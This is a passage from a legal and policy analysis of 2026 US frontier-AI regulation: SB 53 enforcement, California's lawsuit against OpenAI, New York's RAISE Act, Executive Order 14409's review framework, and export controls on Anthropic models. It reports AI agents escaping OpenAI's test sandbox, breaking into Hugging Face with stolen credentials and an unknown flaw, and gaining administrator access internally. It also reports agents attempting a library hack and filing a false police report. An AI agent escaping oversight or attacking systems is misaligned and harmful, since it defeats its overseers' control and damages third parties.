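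The Attorney General could sue OpenAI for failing to comply with its framework or for making a false or misleading statement about its compliance. Ambiguity in the framework would help OpenAI more against the second claim, because SB 53 protects statements that a developer makes in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The law has no such defence for failing to follow the framework. A court would have to decide what the framework meant, and failing to comply with it would be a breach even if OpenAI had sincerely misread it.

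SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation might not worry a large company much, because it is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company with more than $500 million. The EU's fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover. Nolan reports that the total under SB 53 could reach millions of dollars, depending on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The act has no rule for counting violations, so the state might argue for one per missing safeguard, while the developer would argue for one per release.

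The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

#### Changing the duty by changing the words

OpenAI's statement about long-range autonomy gave a narrower reading of the company's duty. If the framework had always meant that, the statement only explained it. Otherwise, OpenAI was changing the framework, and SB 53 requires a developer to publish a material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

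A company could abuse that rule. Suppose it promises in its framework to have outsiders test any High model before release. If it deletes the promise on 1 March, on 2 March releases a High model without that testing, and on 31 March publishes the new framework, it has met the 30-day deadline.

The Attorney General would reply that the old framework was still the published one on 2 March, and that the company had to comply with it until it published another. That seems the better interpretation, because a duty to publish a framework would mean little if an unpublished version could replace the published one. But the act doesn't say so expressly. The EU's Code leaves companies less time to rely on an unpublished version, because its deadline is five business days.

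A company willing to weaken its framework openly doesn't need the manoeuvre, because it can publish weaker wording, give a reason and then release the model. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described SB 53's requirement as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. He was arguing that breaking such an easy rule would be "especially embarrassing", but his description is also a fair criticism of the rule. A developer risks much less by promising "appropriate" safeguards than by making precise promises that the state can enforce.

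Supporters of the law can point out that The Midas Project was able to compare OpenAI's conduct with its promises because OpenAI had published its framework and a safety report on the model. Cyber capabilities have also improved so quickly that safeguards fixed in statute might have gone out of date within a year. These are good reasons to let companies revise their frameworks, but weaker reasons to let them do so without having to meet a minimum standard or persuade anyone.

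### Had a model reached Critical by July?

The Hugging Face break-in raised a similar question about Critical, the level above High in OpenAI's ratings. OpenAI didn't settle on a Critical rating for Astra until September, but the research model mainly responsible for the break-in had attacked a real company in July.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well. If the research model was already Critical and that wording still applied, OpenAI was required to have safeguards in place while developing it. Failing to do so could have violated SB 53, even though nobody outside the company could use the model.

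There is evidence for a Critical rating. Boone reports that OpenAI's agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to get into Hugging Face's servers. No human operator had told the agent to attack the company. This resembles the second part of OpenAI's test for Critical, which concerns new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

But one successful break-in does not satisfy the first part, which concerns unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, and it is unclear how well protected these servers were. Using stolen credentials is a very old method, and exploiting one new flaw is not a new kind of attack. OpenAI should have reviewed the rating carefully in light of the July evidence, but that evidence doesn't show that the model had passed either test.

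SB 53 does not assign any official to decide whether a company has rated its model correctly. If OpenAI's framework leaves the rating to the company's leaders after they have seen the test results, OpenAI complies by following that process, even if outsiders think the rating is wrong. The state would have a stronger case if it found that staff had concluded a model was Critical and the leaders had publicly said otherwise, because that could be a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

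### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In August, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI, contending that the break-in showed a failure to test responsibly, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California went further and opened a formal investigation. At the end of September it served a subpoena, a legal demand for information, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

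Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in the San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Department of Justice says that the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping from the test environment.

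OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The company has also told the Attorney General's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says that in one case, agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

#### The claims, and where SB 53 fits

The complaint's title page cites two laws. The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it tested models in secure sandboxes under constant monitoring.

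The second is California's law on public nuisances, which are things that interfere with the health, comfort or property of a considerable number of people. Public nuisance law began with problems such as smoke and blocked roads, but states have since used it against whole industries. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld an order making three companies pay to deal with lead paint in homes built before 1951. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. In its announcement of the suit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026), the state objects that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

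The complaint's title page does not list SB 53, and neither Boone nor Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, mentions a claim under it. SB 53 could still matter to the case because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, and courts let plaintiffs prove such a practice by showing a breach of another statute. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of failing to comply with its own internal policies, which is very close to an SB 53 claim if those policies were part of its published framework.

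| Law | What the state has to show | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | OpenAI broke its framework, failed to report a critical safety incident or made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Unfair Competition Law | OpenAI used an unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Court orders, and up to $2,500 per violation |
| Public nuisance | OpenAI substantially and unreasonably interfered with a right shared by the public | An order to end or repair the nuisance |

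The comparison suggests why the state would put the older laws first. Neither requires a threat to more than 50 people or $1 billion in property. Both allow a court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, while SB 53 provides only for civil penalties. The older laws' penalty is smaller per violation, but the total can be larger. If a court counted one violation for each of 100,000 misled customers, the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law would be $250 million. Courts have wide discretion over the amount, so that figure is only an illustration.

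The duties in SB 53 are expressly cumulative with those under other laws and do not relieve anyone of them. This would make it difficult for OpenAI to argue that the legislature meant SB 53 to be the only set of rules for this kind of risk.

#### What the state wants, and OpenAI's reply

Boone reports that Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct in question. The complaint's title also lists civil penalties and "abatement", which means ending the nuisance. Barmann writes that the state also wants monetary damages, but the title doesn't list them.

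OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the break-in OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. He also said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. But the state says that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

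The point about other laboratories may hurt OpenAI's defence as much as it helps. It supports the view that the state should set rules for the whole industry instead of making an example of one company. But OpenAI could have foreseen a danger that every major laboratory has identified, and foreseeability is central to the state's case.

The deception claim looks stronger than the nuisance claim. The state can compare what OpenAI said about its monitoring with what happened, and it need not prove that the attack did much damage. For the nuisance claim, it has to persuade a court that a series of mostly minor intrusions amounts to a substantial interference with the public's rights. The more than 80 losses of control help show a pattern, but it is unclear from that figure how many affected anyone outside OpenAI.

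In its complaint, the state criticises OpenAI for deliberately removing safeguards while it trained and tested its models. Testers have good reason to do that, because refusals hide what a model can do, and the EU's Code requires that testers have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. An order banning such tests would make it harder for OpenAI to tell whether a model was High or Critical. The state has a stronger case against the test environment, which OpenAI's agents could break out of, and the monitoring, which did not catch them. An order on those points could make testing safer without stopping it.

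Four days before the state sued, a group of nonprofits filed their own case. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. Its examples include an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties, so the nonprofits are asking for a court order instead. Unlike the state, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice, which may be hard when the agents attacked somebody else.

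### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is much like SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes Hochul's complaint that the original placed broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity". The amendments addressed this by bringing the act closer to SB 53.

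The original version of New York's RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and whose computing costs exceeded $100 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says the final version drops the cost test and adopts California's distinction between frontier developers and large frontier developers. The act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). A San Francisco company that offers its model to New Yorkers would therefore have to comply with both the RAISE Act and SB 53.

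New York's act requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" a safety framework, according to the law firm Davis Polk. They must also file disclosures and report safety incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that an earlier version of the bill counted harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, a narrower test than California's "foreseeable and material risk". Since the amendments follow California's approach, New York's act is likely to have the same gap as California's law for cyberattacks that humans direct.

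The two laws differ more in how the states will run them:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
| Main state body | Office of Emergency Services for reports, Attorney General for penalties | Department of Financial Services |
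| Power to write detailed rules | Very limited | Broad |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Hochul's office gave the 72-hour deadline when she signed the original act, and Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026) lists the same deadline for the final law. California's ordinary deadline is much longer. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that delaying enforcement until January 2027 gives developers more time to prepare.

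The power to write rules could be the most important difference. Pozza and colleagues report that New York gives it to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state agency that supervises banks and insurers. California's Office of Emergency Services can make rules only about accepting federal incident-reporting standards in place of the state's own. California's Department of Technology can recommend changes to the main definitions, but only the legislature can adopt them.

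New York's new office may be able to prevent problems like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. It could, for example, require developers to state in their frameworks exactly which test result triggers each safeguard, and to publish any change before relying on it. Whether it has that power will depend on the wording of the act and probably on a court. Both states' laws could lose much of their effect if Congress passed one of the proposals to override state AI rules.

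## Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished federal review framework

California and New York require large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but the federal government has no comparable law. Its main policy on cyber-capable models is Executive Order 14409, and the part that concerns companies is voluntary. Yet about three weeks after President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, the administration asked OpenAI to withhold a new model from the general public, and OpenAI agreed.

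An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It can direct how officials use powers Congress has already granted, but it cannot by itself create new duties or penalties for companies.

### The cancelled signing

According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), the White House had planned to issue a nearly identical order in late May and had already invited leading AI executives. Trump withdrew the draft hours before the ceremony. Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) attributes the withdrawal to concern that the order could slow American companies in their competition with China.

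The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other organisations received it, while the signed order allows 30. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, reports that some industry officials wanted 14. BGR notes one other significant change, which requires the lead agencies to consult the Secretary of Commerce as well. Just Security identifies another addition, the clause disclaiming any licensing requirement.

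### What Section 3 sets up

Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to build a secret test and a voluntary review process. The departments are the Treasury, the Department of War (the Defense Department's current name) acting through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

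#### The benchmark and who applies it

The departments must develop a "classified benchmarking process" for advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. Section 3 does not mention training compute or company revenue. A small model trained only for hacking could therefore cross the US threshold if it scored well enough, even if it escaped the EU's systemic-risk category.

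The drawback is that developers cannot check for themselves whether the order covers a model. They have to ask the government, which shares its assessments "as appropriate". Under the EU's and California's rules, a company can count its own computing operations and compare the total with the threshold.

The order is unclear about which decision belongs to the Director of NSA. Just after telling the departments to determine the threshold, it says "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", in consultation with other officials. Read literally, this means the Director decides the threshold. IAPS, a think tank, reads it as giving the Director the decision about each model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to cover both decisions.

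The last reading seems the most practical, because the order names nobody else to classify individual models. Whichever reading is right, the order gives companies no way to appeal a classification, and Section 5 rules out any right enforceable in court.

#### Thirty days, then trusted partners

Participating developers let officials examine a covered model for up to 30 days before any trusted partner receives it. The period ends when these first outside organisations get the model, although some news reports describe it as 30 days before public release. The law firm Fenwick points out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the public may have to wait longer.

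Suppose a developer gives the government access to a model on 1 March and trusted partners access on 31 March. If the developer releases the model to the public 45 days later, on 15 May, the public gets it 75 days after the government did. The order does not set a length for the trusted-partner stage, so the 45 days are only an example.

It also has no rule for what happens if officials find a serious problem on day 29. They can ask for more time or a narrower release, but Section 3 gives them no power to require either. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the government and a developer could also agree to restrict a model to trusted partners indefinitely. That seems unlikely for a commercial model without heavy pressure, since the developer needs sales to recover its costs.

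The developer and the government choose the partners together to "promote secure innovation" and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. A bank or power company with early access could look for flaws in its own software before attackers have the same tool. Section 2 separately directs CISA to help smaller defenders, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get access to covered models where appropriate. The order contains no criteria for who counts as trusted.

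#### The clause against licensing

Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. The clause does not remove officials' powers under other laws, which Section 5 expressly preserves. Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to restrict exports of two Anthropic models.

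### What the covered label requires of a developer

The label creates no binding duties for the developer, and the order has no penalty for declining to take part.

| What the developer does | Consequence under the order |
|---|---|
| Never asks whether its model is covered | None |
| Learns that its model is covered | It may offer the government access, but does not have to |
| Gives the government access | The government's access is subject to confidentiality, security and intellectual-property requirements, and the two sides choose trusted partners |
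| Refuses access, or releases the model before the 30 days are over | No fine and no ban |

A company that joins could still take on contractual duties, for example by signing an agreement on how to store the model during the review. The terms of any such agreements are not public.

Declining could also have consequences outside the order. Fenwick notes that the federal government is a significant customer for many of these developers. De Mooy (2026) mentions in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that one way to force cooperation is the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct private industry for national defence. Using the Act would be a separate decision with its own legal basis. In the EU, by contrast, refusing the Commission access to a model can itself lead to a fine.

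### Earlier testing and the Treasury's clearinghouse

The government was testing models before Trump signed the order. NIST, CAISI's parent body, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency and left out some leading developers. *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (Axios, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department announced further testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May.

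CAISI's agreements gave the government access but set no threshold at which a model gained special status. The order adds a threshold and puts the NSA in charge of it, while the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role. This moves the central judgement from a civilian standards body to an intelligence agency, which has much more experience of real intrusions but is far less used to publishing its work.

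De Mooy writes that, within days of the signing, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on models. If so, the instruction had exceptions or did not last, because CAISI and AISI published their assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 23 July.

Section 2(d) covers software flaws that cyber-capable models find. It gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and infrastructure operators, again on a voluntary basis. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which need fixing first and help distribute patches.

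Without coordination, ten companies that scan the same widely used program with similar models may send its maintainers the same report ten times, along with hundreds of false alarms. A shared list of flaws would let the maintainers start with those that endanger the most people.

A shared list of unpatched flaws would also be valuable to an attacker, so the clearinghouse needs strong protection. The NSA's involvement could make some companies hesitate to report flaws, because the agency spies on foreign networks and the order has no rule against using reported flaws for that purpose before they are fixed.

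### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was ready before the framework was finished. In late June, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to give the model only to a small group of partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company in advance to restrict a launch.

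Axios's source said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI gave a more moderate assessment, rating the three versions of the model High rather than Critical for cybersecurity, according to Quartz (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that in tests on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, the strongest version, Sol, found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one.

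The two judgements can both be right, because OpenAI's threshold for a Critical rating is very high. But officials could not have based their judgement on a finished federal process, because the framework was still incomplete and the benchmark was not due until August. Quartz cites a Wall Street Journal report that CAISI was reviewing the models, so the government did have some technical evidence of its own.

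OpenAI launched the limited preview on 26 June. Chief executive Sam Altman called it "bad news" on social media because the company had planned an open launch. He had also told employees that this was not OpenAI's preferred long-term approach.

Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the list of users. Axios described the partners as "government-approved". OpenAI wrote only that their participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean that officials received a list and raised no objection. If officials could veto users, the arrangement would be much closer to licensing than if they were only told who the users were.

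On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given the "green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI released the models that Thursday, 13 days after the restricted preview began. OpenAI told DW that it was working with officials on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

Limiting the number of customers could not have prevented the July break-in at Hugging Face, which involved Sol, because the agents escaped from one of OpenAI's own tests.

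### A framework that companies had to memorise

On 3 August, a White House official said the voluntary framework was complete and had met its deadline. The next day, officials went over it with selected companies. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, counts more than ten, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft.

The administration decided not to publish the framework. The order makes only the benchmarking process secret, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that outside observers had expected to see the framework. The official replied that just because it was unclassified did not mean the White House would "broadcast" it to everyone. Companies at the meeting could not scan or photograph the document, so participants were relying largely on memory a month later, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public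 incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

The public knows about the framework's contents from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, which leaves out open-weight models. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source told Axios in September that the government was in effect telling companies "you know what I mean".

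The framework's definition is an odd fit with the order, because Section 3 bases the label on measured cyber capability, and publishing a model's weights does not make it worse at hacking. The definition may be only a first screen for when companies should contact the government, with the result depending on the NSA's benchmark, but outsiders cannot tell without the framework's text.

According to Axios, the framework limits employees' access to the model during the 30-day review and requires the model to stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Axios also reports that several officials take part and no single office is in charge. These rules matter because a foreign intelligence service that could not steal a model from its developer might try to steal it from a reviewer.

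Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. That makes the results more relevant to what customers will get, but it means the review would probably miss a model still in development, like the research model involved in the Hugging Face break-in. The framework also has no process for publicly reporting incidents that happen before a model's release.

#### Releases and promises since August

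The next major test was GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model in early September to a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days". OpenAI reserved the strongest cyber capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

That sequence looks like the one in Section 3, but OpenAI had its own reasons to be cautious with a model it had rated Critical. Neither the company nor the government has to disclose whether a federal review took place or how it ended. A staged release is therefore weak evidence that the framework is working.

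At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that its four points centre on independent audits and internal controls. As "morally binding" suggests, it is another voluntary arrangement. The federal review framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) listed in *The Many Open Questions* what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covers.

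### Is this licensing in all but name?

Adam Conner, a vice president at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, has made the fullest case that it is, in that Lawfare article and in the think tank's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The government restricted Anthropic's models, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, approved its wider release and then finished a secret set of rules. "No single step creates a licensing regime, but together they amount to one," Conner writes. On this view, a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic will treat a government request as an order.

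Conner objects to secret and unchecked discretion, but not to every federal restriction on a model, and accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Conner gives hypothetical examples of abuse, in which an administration names only one political party as a trusted partner before an election, or delays a company's model while letting a competitor's through.

Some people with very different politics agree that federal review is mandatory in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" that would be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than President Biden's approach. CSET analyst Jessica Ji has argued that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides its model is a security risk.

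By contrast, *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without an existing statutory power or a new law, and that courts would quickly block any attempt. The system therefore depends on companies' consent. The article argues that it could still do harm, because the largest developers may welcome a process that makes them official partners and keeps smaller competitors out.

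These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about pressure and the second is about legal authority. If OpenAI had gone ahead with its open launch on 26 June, it would not have broken Executive Order 14409, whereas a company that sells a medicine without approval breaks the law. But the administration could have responded with the export powers it had just used against Anthropic, and OpenAI would have had to stop serving some or all customers while it argued in court.

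It is harder to show that OpenAI agreed because of this threat. According to Axios, the company began working with the administration on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models. OpenAI also had other reasons to cooperate, such as federal contracts and the risk of blame if criminals misused GPT-5.6. Altman's public complaint shows that OpenAI would have preferred an open launch, but it does not show what the company feared would happen if it refused.

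"De facto licensing" fairly describes how the government handled GPT-5.6. It is less clearly accurate for the whole system, because the public record contains only one release that the government first restricted and then approved. The term may also make the system sound better than it is, since licensing normally involves published criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal, and developers have none of these here.

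### The case for secrecy and a voluntary process

The reasons for keeping the benchmark secret are fairly strong. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to do badly on them, or stop just below the threshold. The tasks might include working attack techniques or unpatched flaws. Publishing the tasks could also show foreign governments which abilities worry the NSA most.

A voluntary process also has advantages. The administration could start one within 60 days, while a bill might take Congress years, and officials can change it as models improve. It also gives defenders a head start. R&D World describes the danger the policy addresses as an adversary having these capabilities before defenders do. A mandatory review might do the same, but a slow one could also delay tools that defenders need, and a similar worry stopped the May draft.

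*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* identifies the weakness of a voluntary process, which is that it cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". It argues that a mandatory review would be feasible for cybersecurity in particular, because a model either exploits a flaw or it doesn't. This is true of a single test, but someone still has to judge how many flaws a model must exploit, and in how well-protected a system, to count as dangerous.

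The arguments for a secret benchmark don't justify hiding the rest of the framework. Publishing how long a review lasts or who can be a trusted partner would not help anyone attack a network. De Mooy, who considers pre-release review reasonable in principle, points to export controls on encryption. For decades, the government published the key lengths that triggered controls while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could do the same for AI by publishing screening criteria, so that developers know when to expect a review, and using a classified test to decide the outcome.

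Secrecy may reduce participation. Semafor reports industry concern that companies left out of the briefings will not volunteer for a process they know little about. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups that wants the framework published. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy nonprofit, objected to the secrecy in a post quoted by Fortune (2026): "If only tech companies know what’s in the rulebook, it doesn’t work."

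### Outside assessors and published criteria

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published two proposals by Mingyan Liu on 9 October. Both would keep the process voluntary and the benchmark classified.

Liu's first concern is that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. Under Liu's proposal, the Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centres as third-party assessors. These centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do long-term technical work for the government and already have secure facilities and suitable staff. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

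The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so the centres do not depend on money from AI developers and have no stake in whether a particular model gets the label. But they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could catch a badly designed test, but might be more reluctant to tell their main customer that a threshold was politically convenient. Their assessment would also use up some of the 30 days unless they worked alongside the NSA's testers.

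The second proposal is for NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on the functions they perform. A regional electricity company could then see whether it qualified and, if not, what it had to do to qualify. De Mooy estimates that roughly 100 organisations had access in early August, all chosen without published criteria.

Publishing the criteria looks like the easier of the two changes, since it needs no new institution and reveals nothing about the benchmark. It would also make favouritism easier to spot, but only if the government also published the list of partners. De Mooy would add a written explanation for each decision, a right of appeal and a presumption that the developer may release its model when the review period ends. With that presumption, OpenAI would have known in June how long the government's request would last.

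## The US export-control order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two new Anthropic models under export-control law, which officials mostly use for physical goods such as advanced chips. Within hours, no customer anywhere could use either model, even in the United States. When the administration asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 in late June, it had therefore just shown that it could restrict a company's models without asking for the company's cooperation.

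### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against hacking, while a few Project Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, for defensive work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the US government's action to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

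An official said the administration first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses these letters to tell an individual company, in private, that it needs a licence for specified exports. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

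Because the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, Anthropic could not comply just by blocking foreign internet addresses. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic apologised to customers and complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

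Business customers would have struggled to identify their foreign users too. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that a company's internal tools may send requests to a model automatically. A foreign engineer at an American bank could have been using Fable 5 through a coding tool without knowing it.

Negotiations began almost at once, and Lutnick lifted the restrictions in two steps:

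| Period | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The general public | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 to 26 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 to 30 June | No customers | US organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees |
| From 1 July | The general public | The approved US organisations, with talks continuing about other partners |

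The 26 June letter also let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models.

In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and tell officials about malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic specifically offered the government earlier access to models that advance national-security capabilities, staff to work alongside the testers, computing power for joint research, and quick warnings about serious ways around its safeguards. It also trained a new filter that blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but the filter also refuses more harmless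 coding requests.

The Commerce Department can reimpose the controls if "circumstances change" or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane objects that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing them and gives Anthropic no right to a hearing or an appeal. The firm represented a company that sued over the order, so it is not neutral, but its description of the letter's terms matches the passages it quotes.

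### Exports that never leave the country

The Export Administration Regulations cover transfers of information as well as shipments of goods. Emailing a controlled technical design from Texas to India is an export. Showing the design to an Indian engineer who works in Texas on a temporary visa is also an export, called a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country. US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, so a permanent resident could read the same design without a licence.

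A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, meaning that the foreign person gets the controlled information. This requirement works reasonably well for blueprints, but it is much harder to apply to an AI model used over the internet, because users receive answers to their questions but never the model itself.

| Invented case | Under the 12 June letter | Under the usual reading of the rules |
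|---|---|---|
| Anthropic copies the model's weights to a server in Paris | Licence needed | An export, if the weights are controlled |
| A French employee in San Francisco works directly with the weights | Licence needed | Probably a deemed export, if the weights are controlled |
| A French customer in Paris asks the model a question | Licence needed | Not an export |
| A French customer on a work visa in Boston asks the model a question | Licence needed | Not a deemed export |

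The order affected the public through the last two cases, where its legal basis is weakest.

### The two powers in the letter

Lutnick relied on two powers. One comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. According to an expert quoted in Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the department had never used this power before.

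The legal definition of "technology" is narrower than the everyday one, which would include a model as capable as Mythos 5. It covers information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the letter didn't identify any such item. Four members of the House, two from each party, asked in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether the department had carried out the interagency and public-notice process that the act requires before it identifies an emerging technology.

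The other power is a rule that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. That risk is plausible, since foreign intelligence services would want Mythos 5. But Lutnick used the rule to require a licence for every foreign person, including those from unlisted countries such as Canada. Mayer Brown calls that scope unprecedented.

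The mismatch probably mattered more than how new either power was. If the letter had covered only users in the listed countries, or users working for those countries' governments, it would have matched the military-intelligence rule, and Anthropic might have been able to keep serving most of its customers.

### Is using a model remotely an export?

BIS had already said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS wrote in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

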